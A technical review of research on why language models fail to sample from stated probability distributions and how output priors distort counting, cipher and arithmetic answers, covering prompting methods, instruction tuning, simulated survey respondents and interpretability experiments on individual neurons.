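To turn a gap of g into a ratio of r between two answers, the temperature must be

T = g / ln r

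This gives a temperature of about 17 for the 70/30 target, where r is 7/3. A three-way target of 50%, 30% and 20% had a gap of 3.75 and would need a temperature of about 7 to put the first two answers in the right ratio. A five-way target with leading shares of 40% and 30% had a gap above 16 and would need at least 56. No finite temperature would work for the even split between 1 and 5, where the gap was 9.21. A user would therefore need a different temperature for each request and have to know the gap in advance.

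High temperatures also raise the probability of every irrelevant token. At a temperature of 1, a token 20 nats below the most likely token is about two billionths as likely. At 17, it is 31% as likely, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of such tokens, so most replies would be nonsense. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures up to 10. The answers still did not fit the target distributions, and many were unreadable.

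Rescaling only the probabilities of the permitted answers avoids nonsensical output. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) did this for opinion questions in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. The average distance between the model's answers and human answers fell from 0.550 to 0.273 for GPT-4, but only from 0.495 to 0.469 for Llama 3 70B. Rescaling keeps the order of the options, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking.

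### Ten ways of asking

Jang and colleagues then tested ten prompts on five target distributions: an even spread over 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven distributions over five options. A model that always gave the most likely answer would have an average distance of 0.54 from these targets. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

| What the prompt asked for or added | Average distance |
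|---|---|
| One draw, with no extra help | 0.52 |
| A report of the model's earlier answers and their error | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions, with the target restated | 0.48 |
| The same kind of report, worded as if about another assistant | 0.50 |
| A warning against repeating one answer | 0.52 |
| Twenty examples in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
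| A written procedure based on a random number | 0.48 |
| A single list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| The probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

The first eight prompts asked for one draw per call, and none came close to the target on average. For the last prompt, GPT-4o wrote out the probabilities and a program drew 200 answers from them. Even with exact probabilities, chance alone would put 200 draws about 0.04 from the target, so GPT-4o's probabilities were essentially exact.

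The written procedure is a standard way to sample. For the 70/30 target, the model picks a random number u between 0 and 1, then answers A if u is below 0.7 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly, but every u it picked was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. On one of the five-option targets, only 20% of its answers matched the u it had just written.

The lists had the right proportions, but they were not random draws. GPT-4o wrote its 20 items in almost the same order in each of ten lists, and for the fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. Taking the first item from each list would again give nearly the same answer every time. When the prompt asked for a one-item list, the distance returned to between 0.30 and 0.60.

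### The effect of training

Instruction tuning made the problem worse in all three pairs of models that Jang and colleagues compared on these targets. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5 7B. Always giving the likeliest answer would also score 0.54. Mistral 7B's answers were also concentrated, although its tuning, as its developers describe it, did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback. The base models did not sample well either, as all three missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30.

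On the same targets, OLMo-2's distance grew at every stage of tuning, from 0.236 to 0.442. Additional training on non-instruction text did not increase the distance for Qwen2.5-Coder, which continues from the same base model as Qwen2.5 7B with trillions more tokens. Its distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model.

As in the comparison by Ansari, only the base models saw worked examples. A further experiment removes this difference by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's and added a fraction α of the difference back to the base:

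weights = base + α × (tuned − base)

Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the released tuned model, and α = 1.25 goes beyond the actual tuning. The table shows the average distance from the five targets.

| Model and tuning | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, first stage only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all stages | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

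This is good evidence that the tuning update itself causes the concentration in these two models. It does not show which part of tuning causes it, because each OLMo-2 stage builds on the one before. All the models compared have seven or eight billion parameters.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) appear to disagree in *UnpredictaBench*. They gave models 448 sampling problems, with 100 calls for each, and counted a problem as passed unless a statistical test clearly rejected the answers. They write that tuning slightly raised the pass rates of three small models, but their tables show lower rates after tuning for two of them. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, passed 16.6% of the text and code problems before tuning and 13.3% after.

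Training can also improve sampling if the examples reward it. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 tuned models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS families to sample from mathematical distributions. On kinds of distribution absent from the training data, the error typically fell to between a quarter and a half of its earlier level. The models also gave more varied replies when asked, for example, to name a random city, but many became worse at arithmetic.

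### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, ask how that person would answer, and repeat this for many invented people, or personas. The method assumes that each reply is a random draw from the answers such people would give.

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that specified race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and had it answer 100 Pew Research Center survey questions, each with a five-point scale. They ran each of 100 persona-question pairs 50 times. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 pairs, and gave one answer in more than 90% of calls for 80 pairs. Real people who share these six traits do not all agree, so the simulated population is too uniform within each group.

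Combining one answer from each of 100 personas gave a distribution that was on average 0.46 from the Pew data. Chance variation in 100 answers would account for no more than about 0.08 of that distance. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not help, as the distance was then 0.48. A single call that asked for the percentages, without any personas, came within 0.22. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3-8B also did better when they described the percentages.

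For simulations that need an answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues used the program that builds the prompts to randomly vary the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona. This cut the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36, or by 21%, without extra calls to the model. In a smaller test, changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words achieved 13% of that improvement. Averaging over several orders reduces the influence of any one position, as it does with counterbalanced answer labels.

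Almost any extra variety would bring such concentrated answers closer to the survey results, so the improvement alone does not show that the new answers are realistic. Better evidence is that, across 25 questions, the gap between Democratic and Republican personas correlated more strongly with the real gap (0.68, up from 0.57). However, the method made results worse on eight questions with only two options, where it raised Qwen2.5 7B's average distance from 0.15 to 0.22.

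### How much the models know

Jang and colleagues conclude that tuned models retain knowledge of the distributions and fail only when sampling from them. Their tests with stated targets cannot establish this, because the prompt already contains the 70/30 split and a model can describe it by copying two numbers. GPT-4o's near-perfect scores show that it can extract the distribution from the instruction, but not that it had any knowledge of the distribution beforehand.

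The survey questions are a better test because the prompt does not contain the answer, and the descriptions were much less accurate on them, with an error of 0.22 instead of 0.03. Meister and colleagues had earlier named the difference between describing a distribution and sampling from it the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". On their three sets of opinion questions, an even split over the options was 0.363 away from the human answers, while the distributions described by five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were between 0.226 and 0.291 away. The descriptions therefore removed only 20% to 38% of the error of an even split. Half of the prompts also included human results for five similar questions, so the models got some of their information from the prompt.

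A description also has an advantage that has little to do with knowledge, because any spread-out guess is likely to score better than a model that repeats one answer, even the most popular one. In the same tests, putting all the probability on the answer people chose most often gave a distance of 0.71, about twice that of an even split.

Jang and colleagues found that even on the 25 questions GPT-4o described worst, its descriptions were closer to the Pew data than its persona answers were, with average distances of 0.34 and 0.49. They infer that describing is the better choice even where the model's knowledge is poor. That is reasonable practical advice, but Meister and colleagues got an average distance of about 0.34 from an even split on other questions, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o knew how people had answered these ones. The survey results support the narrower conclusion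 that the models have partial knowledge of public opinion and that their individual answers convey less of it than their descriptions do.

This difference depends on training. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found it in most general-purpose models, but models trained on data about human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second for its sampled answers and last for its descriptions. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reports that models trained to match survey results also matched them on new questions in the same domain, but could lose other abilities, such as creative writing.

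### Separate calls and long lists

A list can have the right proportions when separate answers do not, so how samples are collected has a large effect on the results. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, for 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions, both in one reply and in 1,000 separate calls. They then used a statistical test to compare each set of samples with the target distribution.

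When models gave all their samples in one long reply, the median model passed the test for one of the 15 distributions, and the best passed for six. When each sample came from a separate call, ten of the 11 models passed for none, and the other passed for one. A test with 1,000 samples detects fairly small errors, so a model can fail without always giving the same answer. The test also ignores the order of the samples, so a list that passes may not be random.

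Gu and colleagues found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote many random digits in one reply, it sometimes repeated the same pattern every ten digits. When it drew one digit per call but could see all its earlier draws, the frequencies were fairly even, but it tended to avoid digits it had drawn recently. Choi and colleagues also found that lists from Llama 3.1 8B had better overall frequencies than separate calls, but successive items in the lists depended on one another.

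In many applications, each call must be independent of the others. Zhao, Du and Wang asked models to write medical quiz questions and place the correct answer at random among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put it at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%. They also asked models to describe people for an image generator, and specified the share of descriptions each group should receive. GPT-4o described men 75% of the time, when the target was 49.5%, and never described a Hispanic person, when the target was 20%.

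Predictable choices are also easy to exploit. Gu and colleagues had Gemini models choose one of four servers to inspect and told them to choose each equally often. An attacker who always targets the least inspected server would succeed 75% of the time against truly random inspections, but 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Random numbers from outside the model

A model can sample from a distribution by applying a fixed rule to a random number supplied in the prompt. Given random numbers between 0 and 1, Qwen3 models with at least four billion parameters converted them into evenly distributed digits. Those with at least eight billion also produced a normal distribution (a bell curve). This supports the view that these models fail at drawing a random number rather than at converting it.

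Models can also carry out the steps of a random-number generator themselves. These programs apply fixed arithmetic to a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same result. Gu and colleagues put the code and a seed in the prompt and let the models work through the steps in writing. For random digits, Qwen3-8B matched the program's output exactly 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, but Qwen3-1.7B only 21.3%. The models struggled with the generator for a normal distribution, which involves multiplying very large numbers. When the models chose the seed themselves, they favoured certain seeds, so their output was biased again.

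Running code is more reliable, but it can fail for a similar reason. The Gemini models wrote correct code with Python's random-number function, yet separate calls returned the same numbers, probably because the system running the code started from the same seed every time. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction.

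*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) gives the model a smaller part of the task. To simulate a coin that lands on 1 with 75% probability, a program flips a fair coin and asks the model whether to accept the result. The correct rule is to accept every 1 but only a third of the 0s, which leaves three 1s for each 0. This reduces the need for randomness but doesn't remove it, because the model still has to choose at random which 0s to accept.

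### When step-by-step reasoning helps

The evidence on whether reasoning helps seems contradictory. Reasoning barely helped GPT-4o in tests by Jang and colleagues, and in *UnpredictaBench* it raised the pass rates of four models by 0 to 3.5 percentage points. But Misaki and Akiba (2025) report in *String Seed of Thought* that some models come close to a true random-number generator when they reason in a particular way.

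In one method, the model first writes a string of random characters and then calculates an answer from it. For example, the characters k, 7 and Q have the standard computer codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. The last digit of the sum is 3. If the digits 0 to 6 mean A and 7 to 9 mean B, the answer is A. Evenly distributed last digits would give a 70/30 split between A and B.

Adding the codes gives a result closer to uniform than the characters themselves. Suppose each character has an odd code 70% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of five codes is then odd 50.5% of the time, because each extra character multiplies the distance from 50% by 0.4. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result.

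This explains the conflict. The silent reasoning that Jang and colleagues requested produced no written steps, so it added no random choices. Their written procedure added only one, the number u, and GPT-4o's choice of u was heavily biased. A long string contains many small random choices, which the arithmetic combines. GPT-4o also improved with the string method, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, its score for a 30/70 coin fell from 0.117, the result of always giving one answer, to 0.010. An actual random number generator scored 0.002. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length by default, but it still scored 0.070 with an ordinary prompt, compared with 0.002 with the string method.

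Smaller models often make mistakes in the arithmetic, and the method also depends on the strings differing between calls. Guo, Lv and colleagues asked six models for random strings drawn from 95 characters (*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, 2026). All six favoured some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29. Adding up the character codes can correct for uneven character use, but not for repeated strings, which always give the same answer. Qwen3.5-27B often began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

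Guo and colleagues instead have the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them position by position, writing 1 where the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 otherwise. If both characters come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be higher, however uneven that distribution is. Ties count as 0, so if 10% of positions tie, a 1 appears 45% of the time. The model then treats the ones and zeros as a binary fraction between 0 and 1 and converts it into a sample from the target distribution. Across five models and five distributions, these samples matched the target more closely than those from both the single-string method and direct requests in 24 of 25 combinations. The method still requires the two strings to be independent, which they may not be, because the same model writes both in a single reply.

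## When the prior overrides a correct computation

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at counting letters and decoding a simple cipher depended heavily on how common the right answer was in ordinary text. For example, GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters, but also answered 30 when there were 29. Because these tasks have one right answer, an output prior shows up as errors, and researchers can test whether the model had the correct answer available and failed to give it.

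### Why probability matters when only one answer is right

Under Bayes' rule, a prior cannot change the result when only one answer fits the input, because the evidence rules out all the others. But McCoy and colleagues argue that a network learns such tasks only approximately, so it gives several answers some likelihood and the prior affects which one it outputs.

Suppose a model's evidence favours the true count over an adjacent number by 1 nat, and its prior makes 30 six times as likely as 29, a difference of 1.79 nats. The log-odds of 30 over 29 are then 2.79 for a list of 30 letters and 0.79 for a list of 29, so 30 is the more probable answer in both cases. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it gets every list of 30 right and every list of 29 wrong, although the evidence is equally strong for both. High accuracy at a common number therefore doesn't show that the model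 counts better there.

McCoy and colleagues asked both models to count the items in lists of 1 to 100 letters or words, with 30 lists of each length. Accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in web text (rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88) than with the number's size (0.57 to 0.81). Because small numbers are also more common, the researchers ran a second test on numbers at least twice as common as their close neighbours. The common numbers and their neighbours had the same average size, but both models were much more accurate when the right answer was a common number.

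The other tasks used 100 sentences from news articles, a second set with some words replaced by unlikely ones of the same length, and a third, even less probable set made by then shuffling the words. When each letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. It put reversed sentences back in order with 97% accuracy for the originals and 53% for the shuffled versions. The effect was smaller for acronyms made from the first letters of seven words, where accuracy fell from 76% for common words to 67% for rare ones.

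Unusual sentences may be harder for reasons other than the prior, so a better test than lower accuracy is whether models make the specific mistake the prior predicts. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but implausible one, so that "Well, if they don't come" became "Well, if they don't code". Both models wrote the original, plausible word more often than the implausible word that was correct. GPT-4 also changed "their owl" to "their own".

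The prior has more influence when the evidence is weak. GPT-4 could hardly decode text whose letters had been shifted ten places along the alphabet, and some of its answers were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The output prior does not explain why GPT-4 was so poor at this cipher, because it decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and only 2% with a shift of two, even though the correct answers were the same sentences. GPT-4 had apparently learned to decode only shifts of one, three and thirteen, which are the most common in web text.

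### Reading the prior in Llama 3

In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) looked for the prior inside the tuned version of Llama 3 8B. They asked the model to count between 1 and 100 identical letters. It was accurate at multiples of ten but scored 0% at most other lengths, and many numbers never appeared among its answers. As with GPT-4, accuracy at round numbers is weak evidence of counting ability, because a model that answers 40 for every list of 36 to 44 letters will always be right when there are 40.

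A random-number probe would have been misleading here, because the tuned models that Ansari tested almost never gave a multiple of ten when asked for a random number up to 100. The models and prompts differ between the two tasks, but the contrast suggests that the numbers a model favours when asked to pick at random are not the ones it defaults to when counting.

In the cipher task, the model sometimes wrote out the right answer and then failed to copy it. In one case it correctly decoded the letters of "infidel" one at a time, then answered "infield". The correct word starts with the token "inf", but the model started with the more likely token "in" and completed it as a common word.

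Zhang and colleagues therefore wanted a probe close to the task. They kept the cipher instructions but told the model to guess the answer before it saw the coded text, without hinting that the answer was an English word. They recorded the logits for the first token of each word in a list of seven-letter words, which ranked the possible answers before the model had evidence for any of them. This works like a content-free input, except that the prompt explicitly asks for a guess.

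They then gave the model the real coded text and compared this ranking with its predictions at each of its 32 layers. Each layer adds its results to a running set of numbers, the residual stream, and the model turns the final values into logits. The logit lens applies that last step to the values at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. For each of 10,000 cipher questions, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between each layer's logits and the ranking from the guessing prompt.

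Zhang and colleagues conclude that only some layers encode the prior, because most layers showed a statistically significant positive correlation either on nearly every question or on almost none. However, their count of significant correlations does not show how large the correlations were. With thousands of words in the comparison, a correlation of 0.02 or 0.03 is enough for significance, so a layer could show a significant correlation on every question even if the prior had little influence on it. The logit lens can also miss information that an early layer holds in a form the final step cannot decode.

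### Correct information that does not reach the answer

The researchers next tried to improve the same model's answers. The simplest method was to add the sentence "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. They also trained the model further (fine-tuning) on 2,000 to 8,000 questions from one task, updating either all of its layers or only one.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
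|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added sentence | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned in all layers | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned in the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added sentence roughly quadrupled accuracy on counting and acronyms, although it contains no information about the answer. The model must therefore have been able to do more of this work than its original answers suggested. It is less certain that the sentence weakened a prior, because it could also have changed how the model approached the task, for example by making it write out more steps. Accuracy on ciphers rose by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

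Fine-tuning worked better, but training can teach a model new things. To guard against memorised answers, Zhang and colleagues tested the model only on answers absent from the training questions, so if 43 was a test answer, no training list had 43 letters. After fine-tuning, the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared and accuracy fell gradually as the lists got longer, as one would expect if the model was really counting.

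This rules out memorised answers but not a newly learned skill. A model trained on lists of 42 and 44 letters might learn a better way to count and then apply it to 43, a number it could already produce. Fifty passes through the training set also amount to 100,000 to 400,000 worked questions, which is a lot of practice just to release an existing ability.

To estimate how much fine-tuning had taught the model, the researchers also fine-tuned it on two tasks where they expected no strong prior: multiplying three-digit numbers, and writing a letter a given number of times. Accuracy also rose on these tasks, but by less. The researchers accept that the model learned something from fine-tuning, but attribute the larger gains on the other tasks to removing the prior. However, multiplication may be harder to learn than reading off first letters, so the size of the gain is an imperfect measure of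 how much of the original error came from a prior.

Researchers can also look for unused information without changing the model, by training a small separate program to predict the right answer from the model's residual stream. Interpretability researchers also call this program a probe, but this report calls it a readout to distinguish it from the prompts that measure a prior. Zhang and colleagues found that readouts did well when training and test questions shared the same answers, but scored 0% when the test answers had not appeared in training. The readouts had memorised answers instead of learning to extract a count.

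Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, had more success with a readout that estimates the count as a quantity. Such a readout can place 11 between 10 and 12 without being trained on examples of 11, which is impossible for a readout that treats each number as a separate category. They asked seven tuned models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 families to count the items in lists of 3 to 15 words. When a model answered wrongly, the readout still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a readout trained on shuffled counts.

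The models made different mistakes on the same lists. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. OLMo 2 32B's most common wrong answers were 11, 8 and 9, and almost all of Llama 3.1 70B's errors were too low. Every model did better on lists of random strings that used about four times as many tokens per item, so splitting words into more tokens did not explain the errors. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that these models usually reach the right count but lose it late in the computation.

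Even a count that can be read very accurately from a model's activations may play no part in its answer. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested this in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They could read the count at the last position of the prompt, but changing it there almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count at every item in the list, from the middle layers onwards, changed the answers of three models but not the other three.

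### Digit frequencies in the training text

If models favour common answers, the training text is the obvious place to look for the cause. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, examined single digits. Benford's law, which holds for many collections of real-world numbers, gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers start with 1 and 4.6% start with 9. The first digits of numbers in a 22.4-terabyte collection of text used to train the OLMo 2 models followed this law closely.

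To test whether models have learned this imbalance, Shao and colleagues built seven arithmetic tasks, including multiplication, solving equations and continuing a sequence. Each task has more than 1,000 questions. The digits 0 to 9 are equally common in the correct answers, so a model that made no errors would use each one 10% of the time. The open models they tested, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, wrote too many small digits. In Mistral 7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the output.

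The imbalance was much larger at the first wrong digit of each incorrect answer, where it came close to Benford's law. One reason is that correct digits dilute the imbalance when all digits are counted. If 90% of a model's digits are correct and one in ten of these is a 1, while 30% of its wrong digits are 1s, then 1s make up only 12% of the total. A weakness of the comparison is that the digits are balanced over all the answers together, but not necessarily at the positions where models tend to go wrong.

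The bias can also affect which number a model picks from a list. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list ending in 2.95, 1.81 and 8.26. It picked 1.81 instead of 8.26. The model was more accurate on this task when the correct digit was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9.

Shao and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the preference arises. On questions where the model was uncertain, small digits gained most of their advantage in the last few layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each position. The feed-forward part has thousands of units called neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation.

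They scored how strongly a neuron's pattern favours each digit. The score ranks the whole vocabulary by the logits that the pattern produces, then divides the sum of the ten digits' ranks by the rank of the digit in question:

score(i) = (sum of the ranks of all ten digits) / (rank of digit i)

If the ten digits held the top ten ranks, their ranks would add up to 55, and their scores would run from 55 for the highest-ranked digit to 5.5 for the tenth. In the late layers, the digit preferences in the residual stream matched those of the feed-forward part much more closely than those of the attention part.

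The scores, summed over all neurons, had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in the OLMo text. This is limited evidence because it compares only ten digits, and any two quantities that fall steadily from 1 to 9 will correlate strongly. For example, a straight line sloping down from 1 to 9 has a correlation of 0.86 with Benford's law. The text also comes from OLMo 2's training data, so it is only a proxy for what the other models were trained on.

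The researchers then pruned, or switched off, the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The share of 1s fell in all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks. Accuracy rose in eleven, fell in four and stayed the same in one, with changes between −1.4 and +1.3 percentage points. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The share of answers that pruning made wrong is calculated from the share it corrected and the change in accuracy.

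| Task | Share of 1s, before and after | Answers corrected | Answers made wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a function | 16.5%, 14.9% | 3.5% | 2.3% | +1.2 points |
| Solving an equation | 15.9%, 14.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% | +0.7 points |
| Finding a root | 16.3%, 13.5% | 5.0% | 5.8% | −0.8 points |
| Continuing a sequence | 14.1%, 12.4% | 4.7% | 3.4% | +1.3 points |

Shao and colleagues argue that the answers corrected by pruning show a causal link between digit bias and arithmetic errors. In one of their persuasive examples, a model reduced an equation to 366k = 5856 and then answered 161, but gave the correct 16 after pruning. However, pruning spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed, and any small disturbance to a network will correct some uncertain answers and spoil others. The fall in the number of 1s is good evidence that the pruned neurons promote the digit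 1, but the evidence that they cause a large share of arithmetic errors is much weaker.

### Changing one neuron

Huang and Liu studied which numbers models prefer when asked to choose one from a range, a task where no number in the range is a wrong answer. They adjusted the activity of a single neuron, a more precise change than pruning allows, and followed the effect through the network. Their main results come from Qwen3-4B, its later version Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, and Qwen3-8B.

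To choose a neuron in Qwen3-4B, they compared requests for a number from 1 to 30 with the same requests for other ranges, such as 1 to 40. They scored each neuron in the last quarter of the layers by multiplying the change in its activity between the two ranges by an estimate of its influence. They used two estimates. One was the neuron's direct effect on the logits of the first digit. The other was a gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the neuron's activity would alter the odds of 17 against the number chosen for the other range.

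This gave a shortlist of 20 neurons. Huang and Liu set each one to zero in turn and kept those whose removal did not change the model's usual answers for the ranges 1 to 10, 1 to 30 and 1 to 100. From these they chose neuron 8172 in layer 29, because removing it most increased the probability of 17 in the range 1 to 40. Earlier exploratory tests had pointed to the same neuron.

They then tested the neuron on new wordings of the request for a number from 1 to 40, with 32 replies to each. Setting it to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 0.02 to 0.77. Zeroing neurons chosen in a similar way raised the share from 0.00 to 0.69 in the 2507 version and from 0.15 to 0.95 in Qwen3-8B. Zeroing each of 100 random neurons with output weights of similar size never raised the model's probability of 17 by more than 0.003. This comparison is a weak test, because the random neurons may have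 been much less active.

In Qwen3-4B, the neuron's activity is normally negative, which seems to favour numbers that start with 2 or 3 over those that start with 1. Setting it to zero removes that advantage and leaves 17 as the strongest remaining candidate. In two wordings, this changed the reply from 23 to 17. The effect also depends on the range, so the neuron does not simply control the number 17. Setting it to zero raised the odds of 17 over 15 in all twelve original wordings for 1 to 40, but lowered them in all twelve for 1 to 30.

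In the 2507 version, the chosen neuron raised the probability of 17 by 0.28 for the range 1 to 35, but by only 0.03 for 1 to 38 and not at all for 1 to 45. A search of two other models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, found no single neuron that met the criteria. In all three models, zeroing left the average distance from a uniform distribution almost unchanged, so it moved the preference to other numbers without removing it.

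#### An edit that outlasts the first digit

In another experiment, a change made before the answer affected its second digit. Qwen3-4B answered 17 to one wording of the request for a number from 1 to 30. When Huang and Liu raised the neuron's activity slightly, from about −9.9 to −8.0, at the last token before the answer, the model answered 15 instead. It wrote "1" first in both cases, and the researchers had stopped interfering before it processed that digit, but the log-odds of "7" over "5" as the next token still fell from +0.39 to −0.03.

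The change lasted because the attention part of every layer stores vectors at each token, and the model uses them to process later tokens. The edit altered the vectors that the layers above it stored at that position, and the model used them when it chose the second digit. Restoring the original vectors in layers 32 and 33 alone undid 68% of the shift and brought back the answer 17.

Huang and Liu also looked at attention heads, the separate units that do this reading. Replacing the output of one head in layer 33 accounted for about 36% of the shift. But replacing the outputs of the layer's other 31 heads together also brought back 17, so the influence did not pass through that head alone.

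This prompt was chosen because the two answers were close in probability. Before the edit, the model gave 17 a probability of 0.60 and 15 a probability of 0.40. Across 18 wordings, the median gap in log-probability between the two numbers was almost 20 nats, too large for a change of 0.4 nats to overcome. On a new wording, a slightly larger edit lowered the log-odds of "7" over "5" from 10.93 to 10.57, but the answer stayed at 17, which shows that a prior can shift without changing the reply.

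### What correlations, pruning and edits can establish

The correlation between neurons and digit frequencies does not establish a cause, because many other features of training could produce the same pattern. To find the source of the wrong counts that OLMo 2 gives most often, Ait Hou and colleagues measured how often each number occurs in 50,000 of the model's training documents and checked which numbers appear in the replies that its preference training rewarded. Neither explained the errors. To show that digit frequencies cause a bias, researchers would have to train models on text with different frequencies, which Shao and colleagues leave to future work.

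Pruning and activation edits test what causes an output in the trained network. If switching off a neuron changes the output, the neuron contributes to it. These tests don't reveal how the neuron came to do so during training, or whether it serves other purposes. When Huang and Liu zeroed the neuron they studied in Qwen3-4B during arithmetic tests, the probability of the correct answer changed by less than 0.01 on average, but by 0.62 on one question.

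An edit can also show that a neuron is able to change an answer without showing that it normally does. To check this, Huang and Liu gave the neuron the activity it would have had if the prompt had asked for all numbers to be equally likely. If the neuron were the main reason that such a request changes the output, this should have moved the model's distribution most of the way to the one the request produces. It moved less than 2% of the way in each of the three models, by a measure based on the divergence between the distributions. They state that they have not found the complete circuit behind the preference for 17 or its origin in training.

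The same error can also have different causes in different models. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 27B both tend to give an even number for odd-length lists. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late feed-forward part, which corrected 20% to 25% of these errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. When they applied the edit to all of Qwen's answers, it corrected 84 but made 182 correct ones wrong. When they tried a range of scalings for the same output, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.5% on even-length lists but fell from 65.3% to 58.1% on odd-length lists.

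Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with a direction in the residual stream that earlier research by others had found to control whether a model relied on its prompt or on remembered facts. When they steered Llama 3 8B towards the prompt, its scores fell to 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms. The bias towards common answers therefore appears to be different from a tendency to rely on memory over the prompt.

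### Which errors newer models have reduced

Reasoning before answering has largely removed some of these errors. GPT-4 formed 3% of acronyms correctly when it had to use the second letter of each word. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, got 99.9% right. On the cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens to reach improbable answers. o1-preview dates from September 2024, so these figures do not describe current systems.

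Short letter-counting questions are now easy for models that reason. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on five such questions, and accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with a high reasoning setting. On one question, GPT-5.4 went from 0 to 100 correct answers out of 100 attempts. Two Claude models were always right in both settings.

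Models still struggle to count long runs of identical items. Dai and Fan measured the longest sequence that each of 205 models could count exactly more often than not. The median was 50 items. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best result was 627. The median grew only 1.6-fold across the release years they covered, while the amount of text a typical model could read grew about 80-fold. Turning reasoning on did not change the median across 77 models that allow both settings. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes help only when a model can match each note to a place in the text, which it cannot do when every item looks the same.

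Beyond these limits, many wrong answers are round numbers, as they were for Llama 3 8B. Models that process video show a related pattern when counting repeated actions. *RepProbe* (2026) reports that 10 made up 13.7% of answers and 12 made up 7.6%, and that answers tended to be numbers with common names (correlation 0.41). Frequency does not fully explain the pattern, because Qwen3-VL favoured "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 favoured "eighteen" when the test compared the probabilities of the words "one" to "twenty".

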